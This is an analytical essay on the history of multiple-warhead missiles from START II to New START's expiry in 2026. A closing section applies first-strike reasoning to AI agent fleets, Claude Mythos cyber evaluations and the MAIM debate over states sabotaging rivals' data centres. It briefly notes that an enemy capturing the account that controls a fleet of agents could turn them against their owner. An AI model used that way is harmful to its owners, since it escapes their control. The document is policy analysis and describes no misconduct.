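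The United States had a good reason of its own to refuse a ban on multiple-warhead missiles at sea. The committee calculated that 1,520 American warheads, or 44 percent, would survive a first strike under START II. This included 378 on bombers. The committee assumed some bombers would be on alert, although it pointed out elsewhere that none had been since September 1991. Without those 378, 1,142 warheads would survive, all but 50 of them on submarines. Limiting each submarine missile to one warhead would have removed most of the American ability to retaliate, unless the Navy had built many more submarines.

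### Ratification and the ABM Treaty

The Senate approved START II on 26 January 1996. In the committee's report on the treaty, the chairman, Jesse Helms, questioned whether the ABM Treaty still had any value, since the most likely nuclear danger was now a few missiles launched by accident or by a new nuclear power. Other members disagreed. START II's supporters in Moscow needed the ABM Treaty to survive, so challenges to it in Washington were already undermining START II.

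The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, was slower. Many members feared that Russia would lose security and military parity if it cut its arsenal during an economic crisis, according to EBSCO's *START II Treaty Is Signed*. NATO's expansion made them more suspicious, and the Duma put off a vote in December 1998 when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

To make the treaty easier to accept, the two governments signed a protocol in September 1997 that extended its deadlines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first moved from December 2001 to the end of 2004, and the final one from January 2003 to the end of 2007. The extension would let Russia keep its MIRVed missiles until more of them wore out, and spread the cost of new missiles over more years. On the same day, the two sides signed agreements on which defences against shorter-range missiles the ABM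 Treaty allowed.

The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000, soon after Vladimir Putin's election as president, but with two conditions. The treaty would take effect only after the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the agreements on missile defence, and Russia could leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where Helms and other Republicans opposed them, so neither country was bound by START II's limits even though both had approved the treaty.

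Russia had a military reason to link the two treaties, as Nitze and Timbie had recognised. In the earlier example of 100 missiles under attack, about five warheads survive if each missile carries one, and 24 survive if each carries five. Twenty interceptors that each stopped one warhead would stop all five, but not all 24. The near-term danger was small, because START II would have left Russia with some 2,500 missile warheads and the United States was planning only a limited defence. The danger would have become serious if the United States had later built a much larger defence and struck first.

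George W. Bush, who became president in 2001, wanted a defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea, and he wanted fewer treaties. In November he announced that he would cut the American force to roughly 2,000 deployed warheads without a formal agreement. Woolf (2001), in *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Putin welcomed the cuts but wanted them written into a treaty. On 13 December Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, and the United States left it on 13 June 2002. Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty had never taken effect, so Russia's only obligation under it had been a signatory's duty not to undermine it.

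### What killed the treaty and what was wrong with it

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty gave Russia its reason to leave START II, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* (2022) attributes START II's end to that withdrawal. But START II had already been stalled for two years because the Senate had not approved the 1997 agreements, and it would probably have remained stalled even if Bush had kept the ABM Treaty. The Senate's inaction and Russia's exit both arose from disputes over missile defence, and neither government had decided that multiple warheads on land-based missiles were safe after all.

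The treaty's unequal terms had already hurt its prospects by making the Duma hesitate to ratify it. If the Duma had approved START II in 1996 on the original schedule, the first deadline would have passed six months before the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia would have been down to 65 SS-18s and 1,200 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs, and close to eliminating the rest. It could still have withdrawn, but it would have had to rebuild much of what it had destroyed. The 1997 protocol was meant to save the treaty, but it also meant that Russia did not have to destroy those missiles before the United States left the ABM Treaty.

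Keeping the ABM Treaty would not have fixed START II's faults. Russia would still have had to pay for hundreds of new missiles or accept a smaller force, the United States could still have put warheads back faster, and the Tridents could still have threatened Russian silos. Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed on a partial remedy at Helsinki in March 1997. A third treaty would lower the limit to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads, so Russia could build fewer missiles, and would include measures to destroy the warheads each side removed. But they agreed to start negotiating it only after START II entered into force.

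## Single warheads kept, abandoned and reconsidered, 2002 to 2026

After START II collapsed in June 2002, neither Washington nor Moscow had a legal duty to give up MIRVed ICBMs. A treaty that Presidents Bush and Putin had signed that May capped deployed warheads at 2,200 on each side but let each decide how many to put on each missile. Over the next twelve years the United States still reduced every land-based missile to one warhead, while Russia kept its older MIRVed missiles and built new ones.

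### One warhead on every Minuteman

The United States retired the MX in 2005 and moved some of its warheads onto Minuteman IIIs, according to *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the military news site TWZ. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, still wanted the option of several warheads per missile. When the Air Force cut the Minuteman force by 50 missiles, a senior defence official noted that their warheads could go back onto the remaining missiles, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

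The Obama administration chose single warheads in its Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010. The Air Force then had 450 Minuteman IIIs, some with up to three warheads. According to the government's *2010 nuclear posture review fact sheet*, the purpose of the change was "to increase stability". The review, as quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association, said the change would reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first". The exchange formula supports this. If p is 0.78 and an attacker sends two warheads to each silo, each attacking warhead destroys about 1.4 warheads when the targets are three-warhead missiles, but only 0.48 when they are single-warhead missiles.

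New START, which Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed the same month, did not require the change, although some journalists later reported that it did. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including empty ones. Each side could divide the warheads among its missiles as it liked. But the warhead limit gave the United States a second reason to keep few warheads on land. Four hundred Minutemen with three warheads each would have used 1,200 of the 1,550, leaving 350 for the submarines and bombers.

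Crews began the work at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming and removed the last extra warhead at Malmstrom in Montana on 16 June 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The 2010 review preserved the ability to put stored warheads back on the missiles as a hedge against "technical or geopolitical surprise", according to a summary by the Asan Institute, a South Korean research organisation.

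Russia made no matching promise, so the United States had carried out the START II ban alone. It could accept the risks of one-sided downloading because most of the warheads it expected to survive an attack were at sea.

### New multiple-warhead missiles elsewhere

Russia began to deploy the Yars in 2010. It can carry about four warheads, and Russia bases it on trucks and in silos. Russia also designed the much larger Sarmat, which can carry ten or more, to replace the SS-18. When Putin presented the Sarmat in March 2018, he described it as part of Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the defences that followed. Cost was probably another reason, as Linton Brooks had predicted in the 1990s.

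China put multiple warheads on some of its silo-based missiles by 2015. It says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first. Lalwani and Wheeler describe two explanations for the decision. Some analysts think China wanted to be sure that enough warheads would get through American missile defences if it retaliated after an attack. The China specialist Jeffrey Lewis suggests that China may have adopted a technology associated with counterforce without thinking through the implications, and without changing its plan to retaliate against cities.

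China has about 600 warheads, and American officials expect it to have 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Attacking each of the 450 American silos with two warheads would take 900, more than China has now. By 2035 it could have enough, though the attack would leave American submarines at sea untouched.

India and Pakistan have tested multiple-warhead missiles but have much smaller arsenals. SIPRI estimated that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170 at the start of 2025. Pakistan first tested its Ababeel missile in January 2017 and said it aimed to ensure that its missiles could survive the region's growing missile defences. India tested its Agni-V with several warheads in March 2024. Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented the test as an achievement of Indian scientists and gave no military reason.

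Before either test, Lalwani and Wheeler reported that India's defence research agency was already working on MIRVs, although no prime minister had said whether the country should build them. Two contributors to the Stimson Center collection believed that Indian leaders wanted MIRVs mainly for prestige, in the hope that China would treat India as a major power. The two contributors also estimated that satellites to watch a single missile base around the clock could cost $6.4 billion, more than half of what India then planned to spend on new equipment in a year. A country that cannot afford to find its enemy's launchers has little use for MIRVs in a first strike, but its neighbour may still prepare for one.

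### The end of New START

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, which gave each its best evidence of how many warheads the other's missiles carried. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the treaty's limits. American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

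In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe the limits for another year, without inspections. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and China's growing stockpile. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that China refused to take part.

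Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The news site Axios had reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. Asked about it on 17 February, the American official Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The remaining restraint depended on Lavrov's conditional promise and on the fact that the United States had not decided to add warheads.

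The expiry also ended the two sides' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that if an early-warning satellite stops working in a crisis, analysts may now suspect that the other side has blinded it in order to attack. A government that relies on launching its missiles before they are hit would then have to decide whether to launch with less information and more reason to expect the worst.

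On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump's stated goal had been denuclearisation, but the declaration contained no specific reductions (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

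The obstacle to a three-way treaty is the difference in arsenal size. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each, so equal limits would either let China build many more or require the other two to cut very deeply. The Shenzhen declaration did not address multiple warheads.

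### How many warheads could go back

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in February 2026 how many warheads each side could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

| Weapons | Warheads that could be added | Likely time or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs | about 400 | much labour; refilling 50 empty silos would take several years |
| American submarine missiles | 400 to 500, or 800 to 900 if full | many months, as each boat returns to port |
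| American bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for weapons stored at the bases |
| Russian ICBMs | about 400 | constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian submarine missiles | 200 to 300 | constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian bombers | hundreds | relatively quick |

The American ICBM figure is only 400 because not every Minuteman can take three warheads. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Visually Comparing Sentinel and Minuteman III ICBM* (2026) explained that missiles fitted for the older, smaller Mk12A reentry vehicle can carry three, while those fitted for the larger Mk21A can carry one. If the Air Force filled the first group, about half the force, the 400 missiles would carry 800 warheads, though some of the missiles would need new buses. In February the Federation had said that the other half could carry the extra warheads, but the total was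 the same.

The cost of adding warheads is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 that loading American missiles up to the START II limits would be fairly quick and cost about $100 million. That is very little for a nuclear weapons program, but the same crews and workshops also have to maintain the old missiles and prepare for new ones. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that the Pentagon would not want an upload to compete with replacing the missiles.

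Submarines could take more warheads sooner, but if every missile carried eight, a president would have fewer ways to use only a few warheads, because all those on a missile launch together. The Navy can also reopen four missile tubes on each submarine that it had closed to comply with New START. Congress provided $62 million for this in July 2025, to be spent after 1 March 2026.

### Readiness without an order

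The Air Force has said repeatedly that it could put the warheads back. In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of its Global Strike Command, said "we are ready and prepared to execute" such an order, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). In February 2026 the command told TWZ that it had the capability and the training to do so. Admiral Rich Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that month that the choice was the president's and that "decision space is open", but kept his own recommendation private, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*.

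On 3 March 2026 the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two reentry vehicles from California to the Marshall Islands. It said it had scheduled the test years earlier. This is plausible, since it had flown Minutemen with three test warheads in 2023 and 2024, while New START was still in force (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles*, 2026). *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Air Force gave the same explanation when it launched another Minuteman two days before the Shenzhen summit.

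By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Moscow had announced an order to add warheads to its missiles. In October the Federation of American Scientists still described all 400 Minuteman missiles as carrying one warhead under normal circumstances. That month the Pentagon was reviewing its nuclear strategy to give the president more options in regional wars, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026). Outsiders would have trouble detecting a small increase in warheads, because Global Strike Command does not comment on how it loads its missiles and Russian inspectors can no longer look under the nose cones.

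The next decision concerns the Sentinel, which is to replace the Minuteman in the early 2030s. The Air Force has planned to give each Sentinel one warhead, but in February an official refused to say how many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that it might carry up to two, based on photographs of both missiles and a 2020 Air Force drawing that shows two reentry vehicles. Four hundred Sentinels with two warheads each would carry 800, the same as a fully loaded Minuteman force.

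The Air Force also plans to build 450 new silos, because the old ones have decayed too much to reuse cheaply. It may buy land for up to 120 of them (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026). Since the new silos will replace the old ones one for one, an attacker will have no more aim points than before. But the Air Force has not decided what to do with the old silos, and no treaty now limits how many it may keep. If it maintained them as decoys and kept secret which silos held missiles, as Carter's shelters would have required, there would be 900 aim points for at most 800 warheads.

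### The case for more warheads on land

The argument for uploading starts with China. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts about 460 Chinese ICBMs and 560 Russian ones that the United States would need to target to threaten both forces at once. It puts deployed American warheads at 1,419. The United States would often need more than one warhead for each hardened silo or mobile launcher, and others for airfields, naval bases and command centres.

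The essay defends this targeting as damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's weapons so that fewer reach the United States. The United States promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia, but an enemy may doubt that an American president would risk American cities for them. On this view, the promise is easier to believe if the United States could destroy much of the enemy's force first. The essay accepts that multiple warheads make an ICBM a more tempting target, but considers a growing shortage of warheads the greater danger.

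Its own figures show that filling the Minutemen would not provide two warheads for each of the 1,020 Russian and Chinese ICBMs. That would require 2,040 warheads. The United States has 1,419, and filling the Minutemen would raise this to about 1,819, more than 200 short. A realistic upload of the submarines as well would bring the total to between 2,219 and 2,319. The target list is also longer than it needs to be, because it includes Russian missiles that are not deployed and could not be launched quickly. And however many warheads the United States had, it would have to find the mobile missiles before it could destroy them.

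The argument for more warheads is therefore stronger than the argument for putting them in silos. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours what he calls a modest upload to cover the growing number of Chinese targets, and told CFR that the warheads could go on either ICBMs or submarines. Minutemen, however, respond faster than any other American nuclear weapon, and putting the extra warheads on them would leave the submarines with lighter, more flexible loads.

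CSIS also points to missile defences. China displayed the HQ-29, an interceptor against long-range missiles in mid-flight, at a parade in 2025, and Russia plans to improve its defences around Moscow and elsewhere. The essay does not estimate how many interceptors either country might have, so the size of this problem is hard to judge. American submarine missiles, which already carry several warheads each, are well suited to overwhelming a small defence.

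In 2023 a commission that Congress had set up recommended a different version. As old Minutemen wore out, the Air Force would move their warheads to the remaining missiles and keep the total on land constant. This would put the same number of warheads in fewer silos, which would reverse the reasoning of 2010, though it would not start a race to deploy more warheads.

### Exchange ratios and matching uploads

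The next table applies the exchange formula to the current force, to an upload, and to an example of the commission's idea in which 100 missiles have worn out. It again assumes that p is 0.78, and it leaves out the empty silos.

| American ICBM force | Warheads in silos | Warheads surviving two per silo | Exchange ratio, two per silo | Exchange ratio, one per silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 missiles, one warhead each | 400 | 19 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
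| 300 missiles sharing the same warheads | 400 | 19 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 400 missiles, average of two warheads | 800 | 39 | 0.95 | 1.56 |

The upload doubles the exchange ratio. An attacker who sends one warhead to each silo would destroy more warheads than it uses. If it knew which 200 missiles carried three warheads, it could attack only those and destroy 1.4 warheads for each one used, even if it sent two to each silo. The upload would therefore make an attack on the silos more favorable to the attacker, though much less favorable than an attack on MX missiles in silos would have been.

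The upload would make the silos more attractive targets, but Russia would still gain little by destroying the Minutemen while several American submarines remained at sea. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads, more than twice as many as would survive an attack on all the uploaded silos. The larger danger is that the upload would put another 400 accurate warheads within half an hour of Russian and Chinese silos. In a crisis, leaders in Moscow and Beijing would have more reason to fear losing their missiles if they waited. Supporters of damage limitation want those silos to be at risk, so they cannot easily call this fear an unintended effect of the policy.

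Opponents also expect Russia and China to add warheads in response. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that she did not understand how supporters could expect otherwise, and that the United States would then be "back with the same problem". Breaking Defense's *New START expires* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, told the Senate that Russia can move warheads from storage to missiles "very rapidly". She said the United States should keep Russia within the limits for a year to stop it from "sprinting away".

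There is some room for a compromise. With 1,419 deployed warheads, the United States could add 131 before it passed the old limit and released Russia from Lavrov's promise. That would be enough to put three warheads on each of 65 Minutemen. But it would do little to cover 460 Chinese missiles, and without inspections, Russia might not believe that the upload had stopped there.

Those who want to upload reply that restraint has not worked. Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of Strategic Command, told the same Senate hearing that extending the limits would stop the United States from answering China's build-up and would not constrain Russia in the same way. China has expanded its arsenal while the United States kept its deployed warheads within New START's limits, so American restraint was not enough to stop China. But China might still build faster if the United States added hundreds of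 warheads, and Russia, which has hundreds of its own ready to load, could respond much sooner than China.

### Podvig's defence of silos

Podvig's 2021 defence of MIRVed missiles in silos relies on the Soviet decision in 1969 to plan for retaliation. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had preferred to keep many cheap missiles in weak silos and rely on the option of firing first. After more than a year of work, a commission under the scientist Mstislav Keldysh recommended stronger silos and retaliation after an attack, and the leadership agreed. Podvig finds no evidence that Soviet planners ever meant to disarm the United States. He notes that in the 1970s their MIRVed missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20 percent of the Minuteman silos.

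He also thinks silos suit a country that intends to launch under attack. Commanders can send an order to a silo by cable, and the missile can leave almost at once. No attack can hit every silo at the same moment, so many missiles would have a few minutes between the first explosion and the arrival of the warheads aimed at them. Mobile launchers receive orders less reliably, take longer to fire and have become easier to find. Heavy missiles can carry decoys as well as warheads, which gives the few that escape a better chance against defences.

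Launching under attack makes silos with ten-warhead missiles a poor target only if most of the missiles launch before they are hit. Suppose Russia has 100 such missiles and the United States sends two warheads to each silo. If no missiles launch in time, the exchange ratio is 4.8, as it was for the MX in silos. If 30 launch in time, the ratio is 3.3. Russia would have to launch about 79 to bring it below one.

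But the 30 missiles that escaped, together with the few that survived in their silos, would deliver about 334 warheads. If each missile carried one warhead, they would deliver 33. An American president would care far more about that difference than about destroying more warheads than the attack used, and Podvig is right that in ordinary times the larger number deters better.

Podvig's argument is weaker in a crisis. A US president convinced that Russia was about to fire would expect to face 334 warheads after striking first and 1,000 after waiting. With single-warhead missiles, the numbers would be 33 and 100. Striking first would prevent two-thirds of the attack in both cases, but it would spare the United States 666 warheads if each missile carried ten, and only 67 if each carried one. Podvig's account explains why Russia might feel no hurry to use its missiles, but the United States would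 still have a motive to destroy them.

Russia could reduce this motive by spreading the 1,000 warheads over 1,000 silos, where 200 attacking warheads would destroy only about 156, but this would be too expensive. Podvig points out that even the Soviet Union could not afford to strengthen all of its roughly 1,400 silos, and left 580 as they were in the 1960s.

Podvig extends the argument to China, which he thinks could not limit damage from an American attack by striking first. China's present numbers support this view. He makes an exception for the United States because more warheads on Minuteman missiles would serve a strategy of striking the other side's weapons early, which is why CSIS wants them.

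## AI agents that can strike many targets from one asset, 2025 and 2026

A MIRVed missile in a silo was dangerous because it could reach many targets, a few warheads could destroy it, the enemy knew where it was, and an owner who lost it before launch lost every warhead on board. Submarines, shelters, single-warhead missiles and launch under attack were each meant to remove at least one of these properties.

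None of the four properties depends on nuclear explosives. Since 2025 several writers, many drawing on nuclear deterrence, have asked whether governments might attack one another's artificial intelligence (AI) systems before anyone could use them for war. This section uses published evidence about AI systems and the published debate over sabotaging them, but the four-property test, the exchange ratio for a data centre and the parallels with de-MIRVing are inferences from the missile record.

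### Fleets of agents in 2026

An AI agent is a program, built on a model such as Anthropic's Claude, that pursues a goal through many steps, for example by searching files and writing and running code. One operator can run many copies at once. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini described 16 agents that worked in parallel without active human intervention. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000 in total, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run.

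Researchers later set a much larger fleet, of about 950 agents, to search a massive DNA database, according to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the agents found what the company describes as a new enzyme system, with only high-level direction from its scientists. Neither fleet attacked anything, but together they show that one organisation can direct dozens or hundreds of agents at a common task.

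Much of the public evidence about attacks concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could find weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of this evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a software flaw from working out how to exploit it. The review combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months.

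Mythos's improvement over earlier models at finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

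*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every time. But Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could do much against well-defended systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people still had to direct the models and check their results.

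### Which asset is most like a missile in a silo

Three kinds of asset might be comparable to a multiple-warhead missile: a data centre that runs many agents, a single account or server that controls them, and a stock of software flaws known only to its owner. The answers in the table are inferences.

| Property | Data centre | Controlling account or server | Stock of undisclosed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
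| One asset reaches many targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few shots destroy it | Probably | Yes | One flaw at a time |
| The enemy knows where it is | Usually, if it is large | Often not | No |
| Loss before use forfeits every shot | Only if nothing can replace it in time | Until the owner regains control | Yes, against repaired software |

A large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Such a building is far weaker than a missile silo, so an attacker could attack it with conventional weapons. But the attacker may not know which of a company's data centres is running a particular fleet of agents on a given day.

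The fourth property is the doubtful one, because destroying the building destroys the chips, but the owner can keep a copy of the model elsewhere. The owner loses the ability to attack only if it has no other site with enough free chips and cannot prepare one in time. That might well happen in a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

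A controlling account or server is the easiest of the three to disable. The company that provides the service can close the account, and an intruder who takes it over can lock the owner out, so one action might stop hundreds of agents. But an enemy may not know which account directs the fleet, and the owner might soon open another. Agents that already have their instructions might also carry on without the account. An enemy that captures the account might also turn the agents against their owner. This danger is smaller for silos, because an enemy that destroys a missile in its silo cannot then fire it.

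*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that a hacker knows about an undisclosed flaw, often called a zero-day, but the software's maker does not, so no repair, or patch, exists. Of the three assets, a stock of such flaws most clearly gives its owner a "use them or lose them" problem. Once the maker issues a patch and users install it, the flaw no longer works against them, however many copies of the information the owner has kept. Waiting is risky because other people are searching the same software for flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos.

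The same stock of software flaws makes a poor target for a first strike because the rival does not know which flaws are in it. The rival can search its own software and patch whatever it finds, much as a barrage covers an area without locating the launchers. But patching harms nobody, so the rival can do it in peacetime without starting a war and has no reason to wait for a crisis. The owner of the flaws may feel pressure to use them early, but they give its rival little reason to strike first.

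Of the three, the data centre is most like a multiple-warhead missile, provided that its owner has no spare capacity elsewhere. It is the only one an enemy can usually find and destroy, so it can create both motives for striking first. The resemblance is stronger if its agents depend on undisclosed software flaws. If the owner needed six months to replace the data centre and software makers patched the flaws within three, the model would survive on a backup, but the planned attack would no longer work by the time the model ran again. The owner would therefore have a reason to use the agents before losing the site, and the enemy would have a reason to destroy it before the owner could use them.

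### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments could deter one another by threatening to sabotage projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A country that alone controlled such AI might develop weapons no rival could resist. Rivals who saw this coming would damage the project first, beginning with covert interference and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every government expected this, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

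They thought the condition was already emerging, but that governments should help keep it stable by making clear how they would escalate, giving rivals some view into their data centres, and building the centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the same idea a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, says it may come about by default, and notes that countries have often sabotaged their rivals' military technology.

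MAIM depends on leading AI projects remaining concentrated, visible and easy to damage, the same characteristics as the missiles START II tried to eliminate. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Cold War deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. He and two colleagues at RAND had earlier warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

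Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that it is meant to stop a weapon before it exists, as the United States has tried to do in Iran, so it requires neither a secure second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. This is a fair answer while the project is unfinished, because a government cannot lose a weapon it does not yet have. But a data centre that trains a new model can also run agents based on the current one. An attack meant to stop the new model would then also disarm the owner, and an owner who expected the attack might want to use the agents first.

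#### Detecting a dangerous project

A government must know when to carry out the sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know. It would mainly watch its rival's chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and better use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones.

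Arnold lists other difficulties. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could recognise it, and the work takes place in many laboratories. Spying good enough to monitor a project may also be good enough to steal from it, which would make the rival more suspicious. A government could miss a real bid for dominance, or see one where its rival was only buying chips for a national cloud service. Each side might then reason that the other would attack if it thought a breakthrough was close, and decide to attack first, out of the same fear as the householder and the burglar in Schelling's story.

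Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that a race to superintelligence would have this problem with or without MAIM. The clearest trigger they propose for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. Even months or years would help only if a rival could tell from outside that people had stopped directing the research.

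#### Dispersal and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and near certainty that retaliation would succeed. They find that AI sabotage lacks some of these and may lack the rest. A state could hide its chips or distribute them over many sites. If an attack destroyed one data centre, the state could move the training elsewhere and rebuild. Mazarr expects a government would have to hit hundreds of targets in its rival's homeland, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons.

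A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM by arguing that all current large-scale projects are vulnerable because they need vast concentrations of chips. The commenter adds that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated if they valued being vulnerable to each other. The first point is stronger for training a model than for running agents. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while hundreds of agents can work on separate tasks in separate places. A government that destroyed a few of its rival's data centres might therefore delay the rival's next model but still face agents running on the current one.

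The two sides also draw different lessons from American nuclear threats. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings to show that a threat can work without a precise red line, noting that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may protect data centres too, which would make threats to sabotage them less credible.

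Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a determined government. The RAND critics noted that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so such a government may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful because it would make the government spend more on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. This is reasonable, but it means that MAIM would only slow a race.

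*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a game. The simplest version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain more from cooperation. Mutual sabotage follows from those assumed payoffs, so it is weak evidence about what governments would do. Later versions allow preemptive strikes, which make the competition less stable. They also add dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI, which could create conditions for cooperation.

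### An exchange ratio for one data centre

The missile formula can show how attractive a target a data centre might be. Suppose a country runs 1,000 agents at one site, each able to attack a different target, and an enemy fires two conventional missiles at the site. If each missile has a 0.78 chance of destroying it, as in the silo examples, the attack eliminates about 952 agents on average, or 476 per missile. The ratio for MX missiles in silos was 4.8.

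If the owner spread the agents evenly over ten sites, the ratio would fall to about 48, and the enemy would need 20 missiles to do the same damage. With one agent at each of 1,000 sites, the ratio would be 0.48, the same as for single-warhead missiles in silos. The numbers are all hypothetical, and the calculation fails in several places.

The first problem with these ratios is their units. In a missile exchange both sides lose warheads, but nobody can say how many agents are worth one missile. A ratio of 476 therefore does not mean that the data centre is a hundred times as tempting a target as an MX silo, and a ratio of 0.48 does not mean that attacking a single agent would be a bad trade.

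Unlike a missile destroyed in its silo, agents can also be restarted elsewhere after an attack destroys their site. If the owner can restart 90 percent of them before it needs them, the attack eliminates only about 95, and the ratio falls from 476 to 48. If it can restart all of them, the attack eliminates none. The ratio depends mainly on how much spare computing capacity the owner has and how quickly it can use it, and an enemy may be unable to observe either.

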